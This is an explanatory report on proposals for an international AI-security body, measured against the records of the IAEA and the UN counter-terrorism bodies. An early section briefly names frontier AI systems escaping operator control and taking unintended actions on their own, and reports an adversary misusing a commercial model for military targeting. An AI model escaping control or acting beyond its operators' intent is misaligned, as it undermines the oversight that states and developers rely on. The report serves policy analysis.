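# International bodies and shared norms for AI in security: the proposals and the record of comparable institutions

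## What an international body on AI and security would do

A multilateral body is an organisation, committee or forum through which several states act together under agreed rules. States have set up such bodies for nuclear material, chemical weapons and terrorism. For artificial intelligence (AI) in security, they have so far produced mainly talks, expert panels and declarations, and many officials and researchers want something stronger. On 24 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such proposals are often modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, or the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee, which reviews how states carry out the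 Security Council's counter-terrorism demands.

### Three meanings of "AI in security"

"AI and security" covers military use, use by police and border agencies, and the dangers of the most capable AI systems. A body built for one of these may be of little use for the others.

Military uses of AI include software that helps commanders choose targets, autonomous weapon systems (weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention) and any AI in the systems that control nuclear forces. The clearest recent case is the US and Israeli attack on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, with help from the Maven Smart System, a US command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir software.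 That first day averaged about one target every 86 seconds, though many teams presumably worked in parallel. According to Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), AI helped US forces find and choose targets, which is different from a weapon selecting its own. But former officials told O'Connor that the humans behind such systems may be unable to keep up.

Police, border guards and counter-terrorism agencies mostly use AI on civilians: facial recognition, tracking in public places, and forecasts of who will commit a crime. In its final report of 2024, a United Nations advisory body on AI found that these uses were growing and raised concerns about due process, surveillance and accountability. The main constraint on these uses is human rights law, whereas in war it is the law of armed conflict. But the two fields overlap. *Artificial intelligence and international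 peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that 96 states met in New York in May 2025 for two days of UN consultations on autonomous weapons, and that many of them welcomed discussing what would happen if police used such weapons.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The worry is that attackers could use these systems to do harm, or that the systems could do harm themselves if their operators lost control of them. The European Union's voluntary code directs AI developers to assess four risks by default: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had already used its model Claude to try to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries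 to target U.S. military*.

That last case is difficult for anyone designing an international body because a civilian product served a military purpose. Bruun and colleagues point out that the UN handles the governance of military and civilian AI separately.

In May 2024 the United Nations advisory body polled 348 experts about AI risks. Three quarters were concerned or very concerned about states' use of AI in armed conflict, 72 per cent about malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, and 65 per cent about state uses that harm individuals, such as mass surveillance. Fewer than half were concerned or very concerned about AI systems taking unintended actions on their own. That last figure would probably be higher today, because the poll predates the AI agents of 2025 and 2026.

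### Why states want a common body, and why they resist one

Harm from AI can cross borders, but national rules apply only within them. A company in one country can train a model that someone in a second country uses against a third, and no single government controls every step.

According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), US and Chinese lawmakers appear to be backing away from more ambitious rules on large-scale AI because each government fears falling behind the other. Each might accept limits if it could be sure that its rival would keep them too. Reliable outside checking would give both some confidence that the other will not exploit their caution.

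Expertise also varies widely between states. The UN received replies from 73 states when it asked for views on autonomous weapons in 2024, but from 31 member states when it asked about military AI more broadly. Bruun and colleagues take the gap as a sign that states have less capacity, or at least less developed positions, on the wider subject. An international body could give states with less expertise knowledge that they cannot produce themselves.

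Secrecy would make inspection difficult. An inspector who wanted to know how an army uses targeting software would have to see its logs, data and rules for approving strikes, which are among the things an army most wants to hide. With frontier AI, the sensitive item is the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, because anyone who copies them has the model.

Governments may also resist international control to preserve a military advantage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that cooperation may not be necessary if the United States can hold its lead through export controls on AI chips and very strong security around model weights. A government that believes this has little reason to let inspectors in. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that centralised control of AI would stifle innovation and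 empower authoritarian uses. An army that can hit 1,000 targets in a day will be reluctant to agree to hit fewer, even though the Iran war is poor evidence that faster targeting wins wars. Nearly nine months in, the United States had still not won, and Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with success.

Cost matters mostly for the more intrusive bodies. An inspectorate needs trained staff, equipment and access every year, while an expert panel needs only authors and a small secretariat.

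### Five jobs, from least to most intrusive

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) finds five processes underlying the many proposals for AI: building scientific consensus, setting standards, auditing, verifying compliance and incentivising compliance. The United Nations advisory body listed seven functions and ranked them by "institutional hardness". Both lists reduce fairly well to five jobs: pooling evidence, setting norms, reviewing conduct, verifying compliance and enforcing it. A single commitment can illustrate all five, such as a promise that no strike recommended by software will go ahead without an officer's approval.

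Pooling evidence requires the least from states, because governments provide only the data they choose to share. Experts gather what is known, such as how often officers overrule the software and which errors recur, and publish an agreed account. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed a Commission on Frontier AI of this type, with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change as one of its models. The UN has since created a 40-member scientific panel on non-military AI.

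A body that sets norms writes shared standards of conduct, which may be voluntary or binding. A state that breaks a voluntary norm suffers embarrassment and perhaps some loss of trust. A binding instrument (a treaty, a protocol or a Security Council decision) creates a legal obligation, so other states can treat a breach as a violation of law. Voluntary norms are quicker to agree and easier for a reluctant government to sign. Treaties need long negotiation and usually ratification at home, and they bind only the states that consent to them. With either kind of norm, states still need some way to check whether others are complying.

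Reviewing conduct is the next step up. In a peer review, experts from other states or from a secretariat read a government's documents, question its officials and report what they find. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) describes weak compliance and few consequences for violations in AI governance today. It recommends continuous assessment that ties violations to a state's international reputation, modeled partly on the World Trade Organization's review of members' trade policies. The weakness of review is that the state controls most of what the reviewers see. They can confirm that a written procedure for approving strikes exists, but they may not be able to tell whether tired officers follow it at night.

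Verification closes that gap with evidence that does not come only from the state concerned, such as tamper-proof logs or short-notice inspections. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. Objections about secrecy become serious once verification is involved.

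Enforcement means punishing a state for a breach, for example with sanctions, market penalties or the loss of voting rights. A body can be good at detecting breaches but unable to punish them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) observes that states have come to regard nuclear and chemical inspections as indispensable, but that enforcement remains difficult when geopolitical tension is high.

The people the United Nations advisory body consulted in 2024 thought that monitoring, verification and enforcement would need treaty obligations first, and that nobody had yet made the case for them in AI. By November 2026, Xinhua had reported Guterres asking for common methods to evaluate and verify the risks of frontier AI. The goals have become more ambitious, but there is still no treaty to support them.

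### Mandates and decision rules

Every body works from a mandate, a written statement of what it may do and for how long. The mandate can rule out subjects before any expert starts work. The UN's scientific panel on AI and its companion forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, may deal only with non-military uses, so neither may examine a military system like Maven.

The decision rule matters as much. Any one state can block a decision under a consensus rule, while majority voting lets a decision stand over a state's objection. Some organisations give certain members' votes more weight. *Decision-making in international organizations* (Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues, 2021) cites figures showing that, of 266 international organisations in 2004, 44 per cent used majority voting, 18 per cent weighted voting and 35 per cent unanimity or consensus. The paper's own analysis of 30 organisations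 between 1980 and 2011 links the move away from unanimity to faster long-run growth in the number of decisions.

An international body that makes more decisions does not necessarily have more influence. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, adopted a resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia and Israel among the five opposed. A majority can pass a text over the objections of the states with the most relevant armies, but General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind those states.

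The Security Council can bind every UN member and impose sanctions. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a substantive resolution, however many others support it. If an AI body relied on the Council for enforcement, China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, could block any action against themselves, and any of the five could do the same for an ally.

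### Output, outcome and impact

Political scientists measure an international body's results at three points. Output is what the body produces, outcome is the change in conduct that follows, and impact is the effect on the underlying problem. *The Performance of International Organizations* (Tallberg, Sommerer and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an endangered species. A resolution to protect the species is output, the implementation of that resolution is outcome, and the change in the species' numbers is impact. For a body on military AI, output would be reports, resolutions and inspections, outcome would be a change in how an army approves strikes, and impact would be fewer people killed by mistake.

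Tallberg and colleagues have good reason to prefer measuring output: a body controls its own documents, whereas domestic politics, weak bureaucracies and economic shocks all affect what states do next. Output is therefore a sensible basis for comparing organisations, but it doesn't show whether any state behaved differently. Impact is what people care about, but deaths in war rise and fall for so many reasons that it is hard to credit a committee with the change. Outcome is the most useful test of whether a body changes what states do.

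The number of states that change their behavior also matters, and *Conceptual framework for increasing legitimacy and trust of sustainability governance* lists the number of actors bound as one of the things to measure. For frontier AI, a simple count would be misleading, because a rule that changed the behavior of two leading states might matter more than one that changed the behavior of forty others.

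Compliance with an institution's rules doesn't show how much the institution has changed what states do. Suppose twenty states set up a Targeting Council and promise that an officer will approve every strike that software recommends. All twenty armies already require this, so inspectors find the signed forms in order and issue twenty clean reports, but the Council has not changed a single strike. Now suppose the Council instead demands ten minutes of human review per target, and armies that used to spend one minute raise this to six. The Council has achieved far more, even though every army is in breach.

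Both patterns occur in practice. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala 2000) explains that for most of their history, the whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so compliance was nearly perfect but the treaties had almost no effect. Most drivers break speed limits, but the limits can still restrain some of them. When the US state of Montana replaced its daytime limit with a duty to drive reasonably, the share of motorists above 80 miles an hour rose from 2 to 5 per cent within months. Most of the new speeders came from out of state, so the effect on locals was small.

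Montana offered a natural experiment, in which one rule changed and the rest stayed much the same. International bodies rarely offer one, so the usual substitute is a counterfactual, an estimate of what states would have done if the body had never existed. This is a thought experiment and open to dispute, but without it a compliance rate is almost no evidence of the body's effect.

States also choose which promises to make, which biases the record further. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, compare this to a school orchestra that loses three quarters of its rehearsals but makes no more mistakes than before, because it has switched to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what states would have done without it. They were responding to the "managerial school", scholars who had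 found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement. Those scholars attributed most breaches to vague rules, weak administration or events beyond a government's control, and recommended help and transparency over punishment. Downs and colleagues accept that finding but don't conclude that enforcement is unimportant, because states have little to gain by cheating on shallow treaties.

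Their argument has a simple core. Let G be what a state gains by cheating once, L what it loses in each period of punishment, n the number of periods, and δ the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. Cheating does not pay if

G ≤ L(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ).

With δ at 0.95, the sum in brackets cannot exceed 19, however long the punishment lasts. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation G grows faster than the benefits that punishment would take away. In a worked example, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a cut of 5 per cent, but even endless punishment cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37 per cent.

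In the example, each side sees the other's violations. That is plausible for tariffs, which traders notice at once, but much less plausible for software inside a military command post. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the expected punishment would halve, and the deepest agreement states could sustain would be even shallower.

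## The IAEA: how nuclear safeguards work and where they failed

The IAEA has spent more than sixty years trying to detect hidden violations. Its inspectors have an easier job than anyone checking military software would, because plutonium and enriched uranium are physical materials that are hard to make and tend to leave traces. Even so, its record is mixed. Iraq ran a large secret weapons programme until 1991 despite regular inspections, and North Korea built a bomb after inspectors had caught it cheating.

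### The legal chain

The IAEA's Statute took effect in 1957 and required the agency to spread civil nuclear technology and to make sure that its help did not serve a military purpose. Membership does not by itself oblige a state to admit inspectors. Early safeguards covered only particular items, such as a reactor that a supplier had sold on condition that the IAEA would monitor it. India, Israel and Pakistan still have agreements of this type, so the agency can verify that some of their reactors are used peacefully but has no access to their weapons plants.

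The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, made inspection a general requirement. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, the five that hold vetoes in the Security Council. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear activities. In exchange, the treaty affirms each party's right to civil nuclear technology and commits all parties to negotiate disarmament in good faith. A party can leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

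The NPT leaves the details of what inspectors may do to a comprehensive safeguards agreement that each state concludes with the IAEA, based on a standard text from the early 1970s. The agreement covers all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, including material the state has failed to declare. In practice, inspectors worked almost entirely at declared sites for the first two decades.

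Under the original rules, a state normally had to give the IAEA the design of a new facility no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. By then, the plant might be nearly finished. A revised rule, modified Code 3.1, requires the design as soon as the state decides to build.

The Additional Protocol, which the agency introduced in 1997, is voluntary and goes much further. A state that adopts it also declares its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts and any fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places and take samples, usually at 24 hours' notice. At the end of 2024, by the IAEA's count, 182 states had comprehensive agreements in force, and 137 also had Additional Protocols.

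### One safeguards cycle

The cycle starts with a declaration, in which the state sends the agency the design of each facility and a list of the nuclear material inside it. Inspectors then walk through the facility with the design drawings, looking for pipework or rooms missing from them.

From then on the operator keeps accounts, much as a bank does, and records everything that enters or leaves. About once a year the operator measures the whole stock, and the agency checks the balance:

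material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

A plant that starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg, ships 990 kg and ends with 207 kg has 3 kg unaccounted for. This can happen without theft, because plutonium sticks to the inside of pipes, some of it ends up in waste, and every scale and detector has some error.

Seals and cameras monitor nuclear material between inspectors' visits. If a seal on a container is intact, inspectors can assume that the contents have not changed and need not measure them again. The agency calls this continuity of knowledge. If somebody cuts a seal or a camera stops recording, inspectors can restore continuity only by measuring the contents again.

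During an inspection, agency staff count items, compare them with the facility's accounts, check the seals, measure a random selection with radiation detectors and send some samples to laboratories. They may also wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, because enrichment plants shed microscopic particles that are very hard to clean away. A laboratory can measure how highly enriched the uranium in a single particle is. If a plant has declared enrichment to 5 per cent and a cloth picks up a particle at 60 per cent, the operator has to explain the difference, even if the accounts balance.

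Every year the agency draws a conclusion for each state. The strongest is the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful activities. For most other states, the agency vouches only for the material they declared. The IAEA reached the broader conclusion for 75 states for 2024. Another 61 had Additional Protocols, but the agency was still evaluating whether they had undeclared material or activities. It drew no conclusion for 15 states with little or no nuclear material, whose outdated exemptions leave inspectors too little information. A year later the number of broader conclusions was still 75, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c): Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025* (2026) from the EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service. The agency therefore cannot yet rule out a hidden programme in most countries, although it has no particular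 reason to suspect one in most of them.

If inspectors suspect a breach, the Director General reports it to the 35-member Board of Governors. The Board decides most questions by a simple majority of those voting, so no single government can block a finding. The Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Board can also cut off the agency's assistance to the state. The Security Council decides on sanctions, which any of its five permanent members can veto.

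Safeguards are fairly cheap. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) puts the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. The agency employs about 2,500 people, including a few hundred inspectors. In 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 field activities at over 1,300 sites. Member states have frozen the budget in cash terms, 3.8 per cent a year below what the secretariat had proposed, while the amount of nuclear material to monitor keeps growing.

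### What the accounts can miss

The agency measures its task in significant quantities, each roughly the amount of material from which somebody might make one nuclear bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this amount is 8 kg, and for highly enriched uranium it is 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Critics have long considered these figures too high, since the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

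Now take a plant that handles 1,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 0.3 per cent. The standard error of the annual balance is then 3 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, the balance will often be off by a few kilograms in either direction, so the agency has to choose a level at which to raise the alarm. Suppose it accepts a false alarm in 5 per cent of honest years. Assuming normally distributed errors, the alarm must sit 1.645 standard errors above zero, at 4.9 kg. To be 95 per cent sure of crossing that line, the true loss must be a further 1.645 standard errors higher:

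(1.645 + 1.645) × 3 kg ≈ 9.9 kg.

That is more than one significant quantity. A theft of exactly 8 kg, enough for a bomb, would set off the alarm about 85 per cent of the time. The agency could lower the alarm threshold to 2 kg and catch about 98 per cent of such thefts, but it would then also raise a false alarm about one year in four at a plant where nothing had been stolen. A government that wanted to discredit the inspectors could use those false alarms against them.

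Theft is much harder to detect at larger plants. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. With the same 0.3 per cent error, the standard error is 24 kg, and the loss needed for 95 per cent detection is 79 kg, enough for nearly ten bombs. A theft of 8 kg would raise the alarm only about 9 per cent of the time, hardly more often than if nothing had been stolen. An error of 0.3 per cent is also optimistic for reprocessing, where the IAEA's planning figure is about 1 per cent.

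More frequent balances help because less material passes through the plant between measurements. They catch a sudden theft sooner, but a badly calibrated instrument repeats its error in every monthly balance. The agency relies mostly on other measures to cover what the balances miss. A thief would have to get the 8 kg past cameras and radiation detectors and out of a building whose exits inspectors have mapped, all without breaking a seal. The agency may also station inspectors permanently at the largest plants. Each of these methods is imperfect, but a thief has to beat all of them at once without knowing which container the inspectors will choose to measure.

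Accounting and cameras work only at sites inspectors know about. To find secret plants, the agency depends on environmental samples, satellite images, trade data, tips from national intelligence services and the wider access that the Additional Protocol provides.

### Why states let inspectors in

Governments had reasons to accept all this. The agency's programme of technical help, worth €129.1 million in 2026, supports work such as radiotherapy for cancer and pest control in farming. A country with no reactors benefits from this help and takes on little burden in return, because it has almost nothing to inspect. The IAEA has 180 member states, twenty of which joined in the past ten years, and in the budget document its Director General, Rafael Grossi, links this growth to demand for such applications.

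Access to reactors and fuel probably mattered more to states that could have built a bomb. The NPT bars its parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states without safeguards. Since 1992 the main exporters have generally also refused to sell to states without safeguards on all their nuclear material, though they have made an exception for India since 2008. A state that cheats therefore risks losing its fuel supply. In the inequality of Downs and colleagues, this raises L, the loss in each period of punishment, without requiring a Security Council vote, provided that the exporters act together.

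The bargain doesn't fully explain why most members never built a bomb. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan hard in the 1970s to drop their weapons work. Many other members would never have tried to build a bomb, and statistical studies disagree about how much the treaty itself restrained the rest. Civil nuclear help has also been misused. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

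### Iraq: the wrong buildings

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and accepted comprehensive safeguards. By the late 1980s inspectors were visiting its main nuclear complex at Tuwaitha about twice a year. They checked the declared reactor fuel and reported that none was missing, which was essentially correct. But Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at Tuwaitha that the inspectors never entered, and at large sites elsewhere that Iraq had not declared.

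The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991. The Security Council then gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq, and within months inspectors had uncovered a huge effort to enrich uranium with electromagnets. When inspectors at one site photographed lorries carrying the equipment away, Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The inspectors also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to extract bomb material from fuel it had declared to the IAEA. Inspections were about six months apart, so Iraq might have had time to extract the material between visits.

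The IAEA's members learned from this failure. In 1992 the Board confirmed that the agency could demand special inspections at undeclared sites. The new rule on early design information dates from the same period, and the Additional Protocol followed in 1997.

The later inspections in Iraq are less well remembered as a success. Inspectors returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and Britain had already decided on war and invaded anyway. American search teams later confirmed that the inspectors had been right.

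### South Africa: checking a state that wanted to be checked

South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret, took them apart around 1990 and joined the NPT in 1991. It did not disclose the weapons until March 1993. The IAEA then had to establish that the government had declared all its bomb material, which is much harder than checking that a known stock is still in place.

Inspectors used the old operating records of South Africa's enrichment plant to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it could have produced over more than a decade, then compared the estimate with what the country had declared. The first comparison left an apparent gap, and they had to study the plant's waste and breakdowns to narrow it. South Africa helped by opening its records and letting them visit any place they had reason to see. Inspectors also watched workers make the shafts for underground nuclear tests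 unusable. In the end, the agency found no sign that the declaration was incomplete.

The government dismantled the bombs before it let the inspectors in, as the Cold War and apartheid were ending, so the IAEA did not cause this disarmament. The agency made the disarmament believable to neighbours and trading partners, who would otherwise have had to rely on the word of a government that had hidden six bombs from them.

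### North Korea: detection without enforcement

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but delayed its safeguards agreement until 1992. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had obtained less than 100 grams. After separation, some plutonium slowly decays into americium, so inspectors could use the ratio of the two in their samples to estimate when the plutonium had been separated. The results showed that North Korea had separated plutonium on several occasions, which meant that it probably had more than it admitted.

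In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection of two sites that seemed to hold the waste from this work. North Korea refused, and in March it gave notice that it would leave the NPT. The Board found it in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council within weeks. So the agency had learned from Iraq, and this time detection worked about as well as anyone could hope.

The Council passed a resolution asking North Korea to reconsider, but it imposed no penalties. China opposed sanctions, and North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, which made even governments that wanted to act nervous. In 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze, which held at the declared site for about eight years. But the United States concluded in 2002 that North Korea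 was also pursuing uranium enrichment in secret, and the deal collapsed. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December, announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

The Security Council imposed its first nuclear sanctions on North Korea only after that test, thirteen years after the Board's finding and too late to stop the country from building a nuclear device. Inspectors came back in 2007 and had to leave again in 2009. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists readiness to return "if and when requested" among the agency's aims.

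### Iran from 2002 to 2024

In August 2002 an Iranian exile group exposed an enrichment plant at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Under the old 180-day rule, Iran could argue that it had not yet had to declare Natanz. But inspectors later found that Iran had clearly breached its obligations by hiding uranium imports and enrichment experiments for years. The Board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, and it reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

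The Council passed six resolutions between 2006 and 2010, four of them with sanctions, but Iran kept installing centrifuges. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the European Union to cap enrichment at 3.67 per cent, keep only a small stock and accept unusually close monitoring, in return for relief from sanctions. The IAEA reported repeatedly that Iran was keeping to the main limits. The United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran began to exceed the limits. This episode is the best evidence from Iran that a verified agreement changed what the country did, and it suggests that Iran was responding mainly to the economic relief. The inspections made other governments willing to offer that relief.

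In February 2021 Iran stopped applying both the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. It also shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops, so the agency no longer knows how many centrifuges the country has. By June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), Iran had an estimated 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg at up to 60 per cent, which is a short technical step from weapons grade. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT has enriched uranium to that level. The 60 per cent material contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or ten to eleven significant quantities. That fits the agency's own estimate, reported in JNS's *IAEA*, that the material would be enough for ten bombs after further enrichment.

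### Iran after the June 2025 finding

On 12 June 2025 the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. The issue predated the stockpile and had stayed open for six years because Iran had never credibly explained the man-made uranium particles that inspectors had picked up on cloth at several undeclared sites. FDD's *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), from a hawkish Washington research institute, quotes the Board as also accusing Iran of "sanitizing locations". Also on 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that morning. The United States attacked three nuclear sites on 22 June, and by the end of the month the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety.

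In early July Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. On 9 September in Cairo, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on steps to resume inspections, but Iran cancelled the arrangement in November. Inspectors reached some undamaged sites during this period. The war that began on 28 February 2026 then stopped all field verification. In March 2026 the IAEA recorded damage to the entrance buildings of the Natanz enrichment plant and severe damage to the heavy-water plant at Khondab, although the Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* describes Iranian nuclear sites as having escaped "major" strikes since June 2025.

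Hopes rose briefly in June 2026. Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant at the start of the month. Later, after a 14-point memorandum on ending the war was signed, Grossi said inspections would go ahead, as Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reports. But the bombed sites stayed closed, and in November Grossi told the Board that inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter.

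The agency normally aims to detect the diversion of unused bomb-grade material within about a month. It has now gone about seventeen months without seeing Iran's. Nobody outside Iran can say with confidence whether the uranium is under rubble or part of it has been moved. Early in 2026 the agency noticed regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of the highly enriched uranium. It asked for access but did not get it. It also does not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant is. FDD argues that the strikes prevented Iran from obtaining nuclear weapons. They wrecked Iran's known enrichment plants, but they also ended the monitoring that could have shown what became of the uranium.

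The Board put off reporting its June 2025 finding to the Security Council for nearly fifteen months. The four Western powers behind the eventual resolution list the delays meeting by meeting in the UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and concede that the Statute required the report all along. Waiting was reasonable to try, but by their account it brought no improvement. On 9 September 2026 the Board voted to refer Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic, since Russia and China can veto any new sanctions.

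The drafters of the 2015 deal anticipated that problem. They arranged for the old UN sanctions to return 30 days after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could only help the sanctions return. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism, and the sanctions returned on 28 September 2025, as Arms Control Today's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* records. But Russia and China dispute that the return was legal, and the voting rule could not make them apply the sanctions. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) found that the committee overseeing the sanctions still had no chair and no panel of experts a year later.

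Iran blames the attacks for the standoff. In a statement to member states in November, it said it had no guarantee against information from inspections reaching the United States, a member of the Board, and guiding new strikes. The fear has some basis, because inspectors would establish exactly where the surviving uranium is. It is a weaker excuse for shutting them out of small research reactors and a medical-isotope plant that the June 2025 strikes did not hit. The four Western powers told the Board that no technical obstacle remained, and Grossi insists that Iran cannot suspend its obligations under any circumstances. On 29 November, *Iran's nuclear chief* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, reported a further condition, that Iran will not allow inspections of attacked or threatened sites while the IAEA refuses to condemn the strikes.

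## Monitoring counter-terrorism: the UN committee and the Financial Action Task Force

Governments also monitor one another's work against terrorism, though far less intrusively than IAEA inspectors monitor nuclear plants. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee discusses its findings with each state in private and cannot impose penalties. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that writes rules against money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes its ratings and names the countries that fall short, which banks then treat as riskier. In autumn 2001, both bodies began pressing states to outlaw terrorist financing, so their records make a fairly good comparison.

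### How the committee reviews a state

On 28 September 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373. It requires every UN member to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and control its borders. The resolution laid down general law for all states, whereas Council resolutions usually deal with a particular conflict. Because the Council used its binding powers, no parliament had to ratify it. More than 40 later resolutions have added duties on matters such as foreign fighters and aviation security.

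The committee that monitors these duties consists of the Council's 15 members. A staff of experts, the Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED), has supported it since 2004. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *What We Do* describes CTED's two main tools, a desk assessment and a country visit.

For the desk assessment, CTED completes a long survey of a state's laws and institutions, using information from the government, international organisations and public sources. Only that state sees the result. The committee also selects countries for visits, partly by risk, but the experts can go only if the government agrees. CTED's visits are short, lasting six days in Bulgaria in April 2022 and five in Malta in March 2025. CTED then drafts a report with recommendations, which the host must approve before the committee adopts it.

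The last step is to find somebody to pay for improvements. Neither the committee nor CTED runs aid programmes, according to the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Facilitation of Technical Assistance*. CTED tells donors and other UN agencies what the state lacks, and they may offer help, for example with collecting data on airline passengers. A poor state may welcome a critical report, since a documented weakness can attract training and equipment.

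By September 2024 the UN Counter-Terrorism Committee Executive Directorate (CTED) had made more than 205 visits to over 119 states, or about ten a year since the first in 2005. Roughly seventy UN members had never had one. CTED had put 52 of its visit reports, some only in part, on a password-protected UN platform. Outsiders now see less than they did at the start. The UN Counter-Terrorism Committee's *Assessments* still offers governments' reports on themselves from 2001 to 2006, but the UN keeps the later ones private. The Security Council also ended the committee's global surveys of progress in 2021.

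### The case for private review

More than 140 governments had adopted new counter-terrorism laws by 2012. Resolution 1373 was partly responsible, but American pressure and further attacks in Europe and Asia also pushed governments to act.

Naureen Chowdhury Fink, who has worked at CTED and represented Britain on the committee, describes their achievements in The Global Observatory's *CTED's Mandate Renewal* (2025). CTED is the only body that examines every country by a consistent method across the whole field of counter-terrorism. Preparing for a visit also makes a government's ministries talk to one another. In 2016 CTED brought together police, prosecutors and judges from every country in South Asia's regional association, including India and Pakistan, to build what Fink calls "habits of cooperation". States with little expertise gain most from this sort of work. The committee has also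 issued non-binding principles on subjects such as drones and financial technology.

Bonnefont, Sarfati and Ipe argue in *Continuity Amid Change* (2021) that consent has advantages. It gives CTED access to officials and gives the government a reason to take the findings seriously. An interior ministry may admit in private that its border posts cannot search a watch list, but it would be very unlikely to do so if newspapers were going to report it.

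There is little evidence, though, of what states do next. Fink finds the committee's influence easiest to identify in the few countries that have volunteered to report back, among them Switzerland, the Philippines and the Maldives. Even these governments choose which recommendations to discuss.

### Late reports and broad laws

According to Fink, CTED sometimes completes a report long after the visit, and sometimes never completes it. The aid agencies that are supposed to act on the reports often have no access to them. Finland has published one of its reports in full, which few states have done. In 2021 the Security Council asked CTED to review the effectiveness, timeliness and impact of its visits and recommendations. Four years later, neither the public nor most UN members had seen the review. After two decades of visits, outsiders still cannot tell how many of the recommendations states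 have carried out.

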